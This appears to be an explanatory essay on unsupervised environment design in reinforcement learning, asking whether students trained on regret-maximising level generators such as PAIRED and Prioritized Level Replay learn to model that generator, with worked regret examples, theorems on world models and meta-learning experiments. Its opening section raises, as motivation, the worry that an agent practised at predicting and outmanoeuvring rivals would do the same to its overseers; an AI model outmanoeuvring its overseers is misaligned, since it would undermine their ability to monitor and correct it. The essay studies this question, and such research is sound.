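# Whether adversarial environment generators still teach students to model an opponent

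## Level generators, regret, and what counts as modelling an opponent

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods for training artificial agents in simulation. A student learns by trial and error to act in an environment, and a generator chooses which environments the student trains in. In the best-known versions, the generator earns reward for finding environments where the student does worse than it could have. Those environments change as the student improves, so the training stays matched to its ability without anyone planning a curriculum in advance.

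When two agents learn a game by playing against each other, each one's progress makes the other's task harder. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) lists competition among the known sources of complex skills, including some that no developer foresaw. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) says that many of the field's prominent successes relied on a curriculum that adapted to the learner, whether by changing the opponents, the game levels or the parameters of a simulator.

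Training against rivals and training on generated levels may still differ in what the student learns. An agent that trains against rivals benefits from predicting them, and is usually assumed to learn to do so. A developer might want the adaptive pressure without that skill, for instance because they worry that an agent practised at predicting and outmanoeuvring others would do the same to the people who oversee it. A level generator is also an adversary, though it might seem to offer that pressure without teaching the skill, since no rival moves inside the game. Its objective opposes the student's, it changes in response to the student, and its levels may contain regularities that the student could learn. Does the student therefore learn to model its generator, and in what sense of "model"?

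### The setting

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent finishes the task or runs out of time. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later ones usually counting slightly less.

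Often the agent has only partial observation, meaning it sees some of the state and must work out or remember the rest. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the student sees a five-by-five patch of tiles and the direction it faces, so it needs memory. A recurrent network provides this by carrying information from one step to the next.

In opponent self-play, an agent trains in a game against current or past copies of itself. The copies respond to what happens during the episode, so the agent's best action may depend on what a copy will do next.

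A level is one fully specified environment, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal fixed. To describe a space of levels, Dennis and colleagues define an underspecified environment, which has the usual components (actions, observations, states, a rule for how states change, and rewards) plus a set Θ of free parameters. Choosing a value θ from Θ yields a level. For a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin, θ could be the arrangement of the objects. The general definition also lets θ change at every time step, so an adversary can interfere mid-episode, but in the mazes θ is fixed once play begins. Formally, a generator is a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels.

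Jiang (2023) points out in the doctoral thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that the standard formulation leaves θ out of the student's observations. The student has to explore to find out which maze it is in. It does not see the generator either, so it can learn about the generator only through the levels and the rewards it collects in them.

### Three ways to choose a level

The simplest generator draws levels at random, which is called domain randomization. It needs no information about the student, but it may rarely produce instructive levels. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) describe a student that trained on randomly scattered obstacles and then failed to find the goal in a simple four-room layout. Scattered blocks rarely line up into walls, so the student had never properly learned to walk round one.

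One could instead train the generator to minimise the student's return. Suppose a student in a maze receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·*M*/*T* for reaching the goal at step *M*, out of at most *T* steps, and zero if it never arrives. The generator can then force the return to zero, the lowest possible value, by walling off the goal. The student has nothing to learn from such a maze because no behaviour would raise its return, and the generator cannot do better by building a different one.

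A regret-maximising generator escapes this trap because of what regret measures. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the best achievable return on that level minus the return that π gets there:

regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U is the expected return and π\* is the best policy for that level. On a maze with a walled-off goal, the best achievable return and the student's return are both zero, so the regret is zero. The generator therefore earns no more from an impossible maze than from one the student solves perfectly. To earn any reward, it has to find mazes that some player can solve well and the student cannot.

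The generator also gets a higher reward from easy mazes than from hard ones, provided the student fails both. With *T* = 250, failing a maze that a perfect player solves in 10 steps gives a regret of 0.964, while failing one that takes a perfect player 100 steps gives only 0.64. Jaques and Dennis conclude that the generator does best with the easiest level the student still fails, and has to move on to a harder one when the student masters it. This argument requires a reward that is higher for faster solutions. If every success scored the same, failing a trivial maze and failing a very hard one would give equal regret.

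Each of these generators corresponds to an old rule for making decisions without known probabilities. Random levels correspond to the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. Return-minimising levels correspond to maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Regret-maximising levels correspond to minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Jiang illustrates the difference with an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. Profits are in dollars, and the lowest-profit column is derived from his figures.

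| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average profit | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

In this example, the vendor's order stands for a policy and the weather for a level. In hot weather the best order earns 750 and the small order earns 150, so the small order has a regret of 600. The medium order has the best average and worst-case earnings, but the large order has the lowest maximum regret.

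A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that every such policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that two conditions hold. First, every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the two classes is wider than the spread within either. Second, some single policy succeeds on all the levels where success is possible. Maximin lacks this guarantee. In their two-level counterexample, one policy scores 0 and 0, and another scores 100 and −1. No policy can succeed on the second level, yet maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1.

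### PAIRED, one round at a time

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return on a level, which is generally unknown for a newly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), adds a second learner, the antagonist, which plays the same levels as the student, called the protagonist. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score in place of the best achievable one.

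Each round begins with the generator, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, building a maze. The grid is 15 by 15 tiles with a border of walls, which leaves 169 tiles free. The generator's first action places the agent, its second the goal, and each of the next fifty a block of wall. Placing a block on an occupied tile has no effect, so the maze can end up with fewer than fifty blocks inside the border. While it builds, the generator receives the map so far, the step count and a random vector that allows it to vary its mazes. It does not observe the student, so it adapts to the student only through changes to its weights between rounds.

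Next the student and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished maze, separately and without observing each other. The algorithm then estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return. Finally all three networks update. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the student receives its negative.

Suppose the time limit is 250 steps and each player gets four episodes. The antagonist reaches the goal at steps 50, 75 and 100 and fails once, for returns of 0.82, 0.73, 0.64 and 0. The student reaches it at steps 150 and 200 and fails twice, for returns of 0.46, 0.28, 0 and 0. The antagonist's best return is 0.82 and the student's average is 0.185, so the estimated regret is 0.635. The update makes the generator more likely to build mazes like this one, the antagonist more likely to repeat its quick run, and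 the student more likely to repeat what it did in its two successful episodes. If the student later learns to finish such mazes reliably in 50 steps, its average rises to 0.82 and the generator no longer gets any reward for building them.

The estimate is rough. No antagonist can beat the optimal policy, so, as Jiang notes, the difference in expected returns between the two players is only a lower bound on the true regret. Comparing a best score with an average, however, can raise the estimate. If the student had produced the same four returns as the antagonist, its average would have been 0.5475 and the estimated regret 0.2725, even though the two had performed identically. Dennis and colleagues report that this comparison nevertheless reduced noise and gave the generator a more accurate reward for difficult but solvable mazes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial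 Environment Design*, found a worse problem in a car-racing task. The generator exploited the antagonist's relative strengths and drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, while the student ended up driving badly even on those.

The student's reward matters for the question of modelling. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both players the plain maze reward instead of regret, and this produced more complex behaviour. They suspect that regret is too noisy a signal because it changes with the other player's luck, which the learner can't see. Their tests of transfer to new mazes used the regret version. Under the plain reward, the student's score on a given maze does not depend on any other agent. The generator affects the score only by choosing the maze.

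Dennis and colleagues prove a theorem about what the process would arrive at if it ran to completion. It applies when the student, the antagonist and the generator are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the antagonist and the generator are also jointly playing a best response to the student, then the student's policy is a minimax regret policy. This joint condition lets us treat the antagonist and the generator as a single player whose gain is exactly the student's loss. The game is then two-player and zero-sum, so the result follows from the minimax theorem for such games.

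The joint condition rules out an equilibrium that Jiang describes, in which the student and antagonist both solve one maze perfectly and the generator proposes only that maze. If the two are equally bad at all other mazes, the generator gains nothing by switching, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning mazes that never come up. Only a coordinated change, to a new maze and an antagonist able to solve it, would break the deadlock. Jiang thinks that random starting weights and noise in the design process seem to ease the problem in practice. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can still show that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, but the strength of that guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is.

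The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, although the paper that presents it concedes that multi-agent learning may not converge. Even at equilibrium, the result concerns what the student does on each level and puts no condition on what the student's network represents about the process that made the levels.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Training a designer is hard, and a less demanding approach does without one. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) gets its levels from a random source, which it controls only by requesting a level by number. The method adapts its choice of which levels to replay.

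At the start of each episode the algorithm either draws an unseen random level or replays an old one. After the episode it gives the level a score. The student carries a second network that predicts how much return is still to come, and the score is the average size of that network's errors over the episode. The thought is that levels at the edge of the student's ability give unstable results, and so large errors, whereas hopeless levels yield failure so predictably that the errors stay small. Old scores go out of date as the student changes, and for this reason the chance of replaying a level mixes two terms:

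P(replay) = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

The staleness term grows with the time since the level was last played. The score term ranks all stored levels and weights each by (1/rank) raised to the power 1/β. A small β concentrates the weight on the top-ranked levels. With β = 0.1, the setting in the maze experiments, the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first. Those experiments set ρ to 0.3, so they still chose nearly a third of replays by staleness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same scheme to manage its own store of levels.

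The original method had no theorem behind it until 2021, when Jiang and colleagues treated it as a game between the student and two teachers, one that picks levels for high regret and one that picks at random. Let *p* be the share of training levels that come from the regret-maximising teacher, and let all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − *p*) of the smallest possible, a margin that shrinks to zero only as the random teacher's share does. With returns between 0 and 1 and an even split between the teachers, the margin is 1, so the bound is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

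This led them to a robust variant in which the student still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them; its policy updates only on replayed levels. The variant also replaces raw prediction error with estimates of regret that need no antagonist. One of them, positive value loss, averages the student's prediction errors over the episode but counts only those where the outcome beat the prediction. The other takes the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the student's current prediction. If the process reaches equilibrium and these scores accurately reflect regret, the student follows a minimax regret policy, though Jiang and colleagues make clear that the process is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

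The scores do not always track regret. If the student has never solved a particular solvable maze, its highest return there is zero and its prediction is probably close to zero, so the second estimate is also near zero, as it would be for an impossible maze. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue more generally that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels. The opposite error also occurs. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, ran Prioritized Level Replay on Kinetix, a large space of simulated physics tasks, and compared replay priority with learnability, defined as *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the student's chance of solving the level. Learnability is therefore highest for levels the student solves half the time. In the most complex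 configuration, the algorithm kept giving high priority to low-learnability levels that the student seldom solved. These generators thus choose levels using a proxy for regret, and a student that modelled its generator accurately would have to represent that proxy.

When Parker-Holder and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, the strongest results came from curating random levels, ahead of trained designers such as PAIRED's. Their own method, ACCEL, is close to curation. It makes small random edits to levels with high estimated regret, tests the edited levels, and keeps those that also have high estimated regret.

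Level generators can still be described as opponents. Jiang's thesis calls curriculum learning "inherently a multi-agent problem setting", and the 2021 paper likens replayed levels to the past strategies of a level-making teacher, much as some forms of self-play pit an agent against its rival's earlier strategies. The student and teacher also influence each other. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write the next distribution over levels as a function of the current distribution and the training history, which includes the student's returns. But the "opponent" in Prioritized Level Replay is a random source, a ranked list and a sampling rule. Whether a student could be modelling such an opponent depends largely on what counts as modelling.

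### Three senses of modelling the generator

In the weakest sense, a student models its opponent if it has learned a prior over levels, meaning that its weights encode an expectation of which levels it is likely to face. One test is to train two students with generators that differ only in where they tend to put the goal, then start both in a maze whose opening view is the same for each and gives no clue to the goal's location. If each student heads for the side where its own generator usually put the goal, each has a prior. This doesn't require an adversary, since a random generator with a skewed range of levels would produce the same kind of prior. A student could also have the prior without representing the generator as having aims.

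A goal model is more demanding. It represents what the generator is trying to achieve, and the student can use it to predict the generator's choices. Evidence of a goal model would be a correct expectation about a kind of level the student has never seen. Suppose the student has learned elsewhere what a one-way door does, and the generator then gains the ability to place such doors. Past frequencies give no information about where the doors will be. A student with a goal model would expect them where they most widen the gap between its score and a better player's, and would act on that expectation the first time it met one. General caution about doors could produce much the same behaviour, so the test needs a comparison student trained on random levels.

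In the strongest sense, modelling an opponent means having an adaptation model, which represents how the generator's later choices will respond to the student's behaviour. A student with a goal model might predict that hard corridors are coming, while one with an adaptation model would predict that failing in corridors now leads to more corridors later. Good evidence of an adaptation model would be a student that gives up return in the current episode in a way that changes which levels arrive later, and stops doing so when the experimenter cuts the link between its scores and the choice of levels. The experimenter needs to cut this link because a student may fail an easy maze for many reasons unrelated to strategy.

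The main experiments on PAIRED and Prioritized Level Replay measured returns, solve rates and level complexity, which are only indirect evidence of whether a student models its opponent. The answer may well depend on what counts as modelling. A student might have a detailed prior over its generator's mazes without representing regret or how its own failures shape the next maze.

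## The view that the student learns levels and not the adversary

On one view, a student gains nothing by modelling its generator, so it learns about mazes or racetracks but not about the generator that chose them. No one seems to have defended this view as a whole. Its premises come from papers on environment design and on world models, meaning whatever lets an agent predict the results of its actions. The conclusion about generators isn't in any of those papers, and reaching it from the premises takes several steps of inference.

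### The reward stops at the end of the level

PAIRED rewards the student with minus the estimated regret, so the student may seem to be playing against the antagonist. Written out for a single level θ, with π_S for the student's policy and π_A for the antagonist's, the reward is

reward = U(π_S, θ) − U(π_A, θ)

The student can change only the first term. The antagonist plays the same maze in separate episodes, so nothing the student does there alters the antagonist's score. In the earlier example, subtracting the antagonist's 0.82 turns the student's returns of 0.46, 0.28, 0 and 0 into −0.36, −0.54, −0.82 and −0.82. The gaps between the successes and the failures stay the same, so an update that reinforces the better episodes still reinforces the same ones. Algorithms of this type often subtract a constant to reduce noise without changing which behaviour is reinforced.

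*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives pseudocode for PAIRED in which the student and the antagonist each update on their own ordinary reinforcement-learning loss before the algorithm computes any regret. Only the generator's update uses the regret. Prioritized Level Replay has no antagonist.

The rest is inference. If the student's actions can't affect the antagonist's score, predicting the antagonist can't help the student choose better actions. Predicting the generator could help only by improving the student's guess about which maze it is in. The student also gets no reward for influencing the generator, since the student's return stops when the episode ends. If failing in corridors leads to more corridors in later mazes, no action in the current maze gets credit or blame for that, and only learning that spans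 episodes could change this.

The argument has two small exceptions. First, a student trained on minus regret usually has a second network that predicts its reward, and this network also has to predict the antagonist's score, which differs from maze to maze. If the two networks share layers, the student could end up with some information about the antagonist's strengths, although it wouldn't help the student choose actions. Second, Mediratta and colleagues modified PAIRED to keep the student from falling behind in car racing, adding a term that trains it to copy the antagonist's actions. This gives the student a reason to predict the antagonist, but the antagonist doesn't choose the levels.

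### When the generator's distribution drops out

If a student benefits from guessing which maze it is in, knowing the generator's habits would help it. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) derived a condition under which such guessing has no benefit. They wanted to know when a curriculum distorts a student's later behaviour, so they compared the distribution of levels in training with that in real use. Their equation works equally well for comparing two generators. They state it for the value of a whole policy, but it is easier to follow for a single action.

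Let *h* be the student's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Let Q_θ(*h*, *a*) be the return it can expect from taking action *a* after that history if the level is θ. The student doesn't know θ, so the value of the action is an average over the levels that remain possible, weighted by their probability given the history:

Q(*h*, *a*) = Σ_θ P(θ | *h*) · Q_θ(*h*, *a*)

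By Bayes' rule, those weights are proportional to two factors:

P(θ | *h*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*h* | θ)

The first factor, P(θ), is how often the generator produces level θ. The second is how probable the observations in *h* are on that level, given the student's actions. Only P(θ) depends on the generator. Everything else in the two formulas depends on the level or the student's policy.

Suppose now that the history is compatible with one level only, θ\*. Then P(*h* | θ) is zero for every other level, all the weight falls on θ\*, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

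Q(*h*, *a*) = Q_θ\*(*h*, *a*)

P(θ) no longer appears, so two generators that produce levels with quite different probabilities give every action the same value, as long as each produces θ\* at least sometimes. Jiang and colleagues need this condition because a student whose generator never produces θ\* may not have learned what to do there.

A maze that the student sees in full from above meets the condition at the first step, because the walls, the student's position and the goal together identify the level. One generator might put the goal in the eastern half nine times out of ten, and another only one time out of ten. In any given maze, the shortest route to the goal is the same whichever generator trained the student, so information about where that generator usually puts goals would not help the student.

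The equation also implies, though Jiang and colleagues do not say so, that even when several levels remain possible, the generator affects the value of an action only through the frequencies P(θ). Neither the generator's aim nor its likely response to the student's next failure appears in the equation. If two generators had opposite aims but built the same mazes equally often, the best behaviour would be the same under both. A model of the generator's goal would therefore be useful only for working out the frequencies, for example after the generator changes how often it builds each level. Training gives the student an easier way to keep up with such changes, because it adjusts the student's weights to suit the levels it has recently met.

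The argument so far concerns the best possible policy. A real network has limited capacity and practises mostly on the levels its generator produces most often, so it will probably do worse on other levels, even when it can see everything. The generator has then shaped the student's skills, but it would be odd to call that a model of the generator, because doing worse on unfamiliar levels does not show that the student has any beliefs about what generated the familiar ones.

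### What competence requires a student to know

A capable student does need to model something, and two theorems from Google DeepMind help identify what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision after observing part of its environment. In one example, a doctor who uses patients' symptoms and medical history to judge how much danger they are in moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of such changes, its decisions encode an approximate causal model of the environment, which describes which variables influence which and by how much. Someone could reconstruct this model by observing how the decisions shift from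 one change to the next. When the agent's regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

The proof has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of them. The best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed, and even then the proof doesn't cover a few finely tuned environments. The decision also must not affect the payoff by changing the environment. This excludes mazes, where each step changes the student's position and so what it can reach next. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

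Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that act over many steps. Their agent lives in one environment and follows instructions, each consisting of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that on every instruction its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The error has a limit:

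|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.035 when *n* is 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore encode more accurate models.

The proof infers the agent's estimate from how it bets. For example, the agent must try an action 100 times, and its first move commits it to predicting either that the action will lead to a certain state at most *k* times or that it will do so more often. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent will switch from "more often" to "at most" when *k* reaches about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

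This theorem assumes that the environment is finite and its rules don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees everything and acts without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the last two requirements. For agents that randomize, the bound is looser and δ must be below one half.

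The theorem still doesn't cover students in environment design, because it concerns an agent with many goals in one environment. A PAIRED student pursues one kind of goal in many mazes, and it cannot move from one maze to another. The theorems therefore support the view only by analogy. They suggest that a student able to handle unfamiliar mazes has to know, in some form, that walls block movement and that turning changes what it sees. The generator finishes the maze before the student's first step, and its aims do not appear in any transition probability.

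That argument shows that the student does not need a model of the generator, but the student may still learn one. Richens and colleagues show that the policy encodes a world model. They leave open how the agent uses it, and their proof does not rule out that the policy encodes other things too. Concluding that the student learns no model of the generator requires a further premise, roughly that training builds only what raises the return. This is plausible as a tendency, but no theorem here establishes it.

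*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to the issue. It covers partially observed environments and assumes only that the agent's average regret is low. If an outcome is at least 75% likely after one history and at most 25% likely after another, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two will bet wrongly after at least one of them. By the theorem, an agent that confuses such pairs in 30% of the cases on which it has to bet has an average regret of at least 0.1. To perform well, the agent must therefore keep the two histories apart in memory. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test. This supports the view, because success in a fully visible maze never depends on who built the walls.

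But another of Nayebi's results can be used against this view. When tasks come from a mixture of regimes and the best bet differs between them, an agent needs to track in memory which regime it is in to achieve low regret. Suppose half of a student's mazes come from a random generator and half from a trained designer. Early in the episode, the pattern of walls shows which one built the maze. Later, the student reaches a junction that looks the same in both cases, but the goal is usually to the left in random mazes and to the right in designed ones. A student with low regret would have to remember which one built the maze. Whether real training mixtures have this structure is an empirical question.

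Richens and Everitt's theorem raises a similar difficulty. The causal model it recovers covers everything that influences the payoff, and its variables must include any common cause of two others. A generator that places both the walls and the goal is such a cause. If the theorem extends to mazes, a student that stayed competent under announced changes to its generator would need a model of the generator as well. Ordinary students never receive such announcements, so the case is hypothetical. Still, these theorems let the modeller decide whether the generator belongs to the environment.

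### Transfer to mazes that no generator built

The view predicts that a well-trained student will cope with levels from a different source. In the classic test, Dennis and colleagues took students from five training runs per method and gave each one ten attempts at mazes that a person had designed to be hard. PAIRED's students solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the one called Maze in 18%. Students trained with a return-minimising generator solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random levels solved neither. On easier tests, which changed only the number of blocks, all three kinds of student did reasonably well.

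These numbers are now of historical interest, since PAIRED stopped being the strongest method long ago. Mediratta and colleagues report that their repaired versions of PAIRED generalize better than robust Prioritized Level Replay in car racing and about as well as ACCEL in mazes. Mead and colleagues add keys and locked doors to the mazes. The student can ignore the key in most random mazes of this kind. The instructive mazes are those where a locked door blocks the only route, and they become harder to find by random search as the grid grows. Mead and colleagues find that replay methods fail in the larger mazes, while their own trained generator does substantially better.

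Other recent results are more mixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which varies the task along with the level, compares regret-based replay with random levels on hand-designed problems. On one maze problem involving a red key, replay raised the solve rate from 6% to 62%. When the experimenters sampled tasks differently, random levels did slightly better on the same problem, 28% to 20%, with an interval for replay that ran from 0 to 80%. On several of the larger mazes, every method scored zero. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) reports that on a simulated lunar lander, ACCEL does better in some test environments and the paper's new method does better in others.

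Good transfer fits the view because the person who drew Labyrinth was not trying to maximise anyone's regret, so a student that relied entirely on its generator's habits would have had little to guide it there. Dennis and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for the transfer. PAIRED's generator built long, winding passages, so the small patch that the student saw during training often looked like part of a real maze.

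But a student that did model its generator could get the same scores. It might have both general navigation skills and expectations about its generator, and do well because the skills were enough. The expectations might even help by chance, if human designers also tend to put goals at the end of long corridors. PAIRED's students failed Maze in 82% of attempts, but that rate doesn't show whether they failed because they expected one of their generator's mazes or because they simply got lost. A test would have to compare mazes that are equally hard to navigate, one that fits the generator's usual patterns and one that doesn't. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

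### Most of the maze is out of sight

The most serious objection is to the condition that the history identifies the level. A fully visible maze meets this condition, but in the standard mazes the student sees only a small patch at a time, and its first view fits a vast number of mazes. The student can reduce this uncertainty by exploring, but the extra steps lower its reward. Jiang and colleagues explicitly include uncertainty of this kind among the cases where the training distribution can change the best policy. By the time the goal comes into view, the student has often already made the choices that a good guess would have helped with.

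A small example shows how much guessing the goal's location correctly affects the return. The student starts at a junction between two corridors, east and west, each ten steps long. The goal is at the end of one of them, round a bend, so the student has to walk the full length to find out whether it is there. With a limit of 250 steps and the usual maze reward, choosing correctly gives a return of 0.964. Choosing wrongly takes 30 steps (ten out, ten back and ten more) and gives 0.892. If the generator puts the goal in the east nine times out of ten, going east first gives 0.957 on average and going west first gives 0.899. If it puts the goal in the west nine times out of ten, the two averages are swapped.

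So even when the student is rewarded only for its return within the level, the generator can influence what the student learns, because going east first earns more and training will therefore strengthen that habit. In the method of Mead and colleagues, the generator builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, so the condition cannot hold, even in principle, until the student has seen everything.

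A defender of the view can still make a narrower claim. When a maze is fixed before play starts and the student sees only part of it, the student has a reason to learn how often its generator builds each kind of level, but the equation gives it no separate reason to represent the generator's goal or how the generator will react. Even on this claim, the student has a prior over levels, which is the weakest of the three senses of modelling. How much trained students absorb of their generator's tendencies is an empirical question, which Jiang and colleagues tested by hiding features of the level from the student.

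## The view that the student learns the generator's habits

A second view is that the student learns a prior over levels from the generator. The student can't see the whole level and gets more reward when it guesses the hidden part well, so training should encode in the student's weights how often the generator produces different levels. Support for this view comes from a theoretical argument about agents with memory, some tests of that argument on small tasks, and two experiments in environment design.

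### How training over many levels produces a prior

The theoretical argument comes from research on meta-learning, in which an agent gets a new task in every episode and has to work out during the episode which task it is. A maze student with a recurrent network faces the same problem.

Training episodes in which the student has had the same history *h* up to some point come from different levels, in the same proportions P(θ | *h*) that weighted the levels in the earlier equation for the value of an action. An action that does well on average across these episodes therefore also does well on average given what *h* reveals about the level. Because the student has a memory, it can act differently after different histories, and training can improve its action after each of them. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule or write down a prior, because the training updates average over episodes in which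 levels appear as often as the generator produces them.

Suppose an agent gets a coin of unknown bias in each episode and has to predict the next toss. If training draws the biases evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction after two heads and one tail is a 3/5 chance of heads. If training draws them from a distribution that favours heads, such as Beta(6, 2), which has a mean of 0.75, the best prediction after the same tosses is 8/11, or about 0.73. Two well-trained agents would therefore make different predictions from the same tosses only because their training coins came from different distributions.

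*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on 14 tasks for which the Bayes-optimal behaviour could be calculated. In ten, the agent predicted the next draw from an unknown distribution, and in four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and networks from separate training runs that differed early on ended up behaving in nearly the same way.

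They also compared the networks' memories with those of the optimal agents. They could map each memory state of a network to a state of the optimal agent that gave nearly the same output. The reverse mapping was less accurate, probably because the networks kept distinctions that don't matter. An optimal coin predictor needs only the counts, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, but a network may store them separately. On the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks scored well on one of the two measures of similarity, so the match in outputs is the better evidence.

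These tasks are much simpler than mazes. Mikulik and colleagues caution that the result depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training reaching it, and that either condition may fail in more complex cases. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, extended the comparison to tasks where the hidden state changes or where the agent has to give up reward to get information. In one task, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm is the good one. For example, 0.3 means the third arm. They report that standard recurrent agents struggle to seek information in this way unless part of the network is also trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards. A maze student has to walk down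 a corridor to find out what is there, so its task is more like this one than like predicting coin tosses.

The approximation may also be poor in other ways. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that the representations in ordinary recurrent agents yield overconfident estimates. Even a perfect approximation would have a drawback, because a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew the odds there, as *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes. In a maze from another source, such a student would act as if its generator's frequencies still applied.

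### Apples and bananas

In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when those frequencies are wrong, a problem they call curriculum-induced covariate shift. A covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a system meets in training and those it meets in use. A curriculum tends to cause one because choosing instructive levels changes how often each level feature appears. The shift matters for what they call aleatoric parameters, which are features that the student cannot determine from its history, or could determine only with great difficulty.

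In their first experiment, such a parameter determines which of two fruits is correct in each level. The student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Nothing in the level shows which fruit is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana and 0 for the wrong fruit. In real use, the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always eating the apple therefore gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while always eating the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong.

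If *q* is the share of levels where the apple is correct, choosing the apple earns 3*q* on average and choosing the banana earns 10(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* = 10/13, about 0.77. A curriculum therefore only has to raise the share of apple levels from 0.70 to just above 0.77 to make the apple the better choice.

A regret-driven curriculum can oscillate between apple levels and banana levels. When the student always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and zero on banana levels, so the curriculum replays apple levels. Once apple levels make up more than 10/13 of training, the student does better by switching to the apple. Its regret is then 10 on banana levels and zero on apple levels, so the curriculum replays banana levels until the student switches back. Jiang and colleagues expected this oscillation and found that the share of apple levels swung widely during training.

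They compared three ways of choosing levels, each over ten runs of 200 million steps. The first drew levels at random, with the apple correct 70% of the time. The second, robust Prioritized Level Replay, selected levels by estimated regret, which affected both the rooms and the fruit. The third also used replay but redrew the correct fruit using the apple's true 70% probability, so the curriculum controlled only the rooms. Students trained the third way learned to eat the banana whenever they completed a level, and could handle more rooms. Students trained with ordinary replay had the lowest returns and never settled on the banana.

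The random-level students didn't settle on the banana either, although their share of apple levels stayed fixed. They had trouble with the rooms and doors, and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. So failure to settle doesn't by itself show that a student was following a shifting distribution. Comparing the two kinds of replay is more informative, because both adapted the rooms but only one let the fruit frequencies drift. Jiang and colleagues also tried true apple rates of 0.5 and 0.3. Ordinary replay did less harm as the true rate moved further from 10/13, which meant a larger swing was needed to change which fruit was the better choice. We would expect this if the fruit frequencies caused the harm, and it would be hard to explain if replay had simply taught navigation badly.

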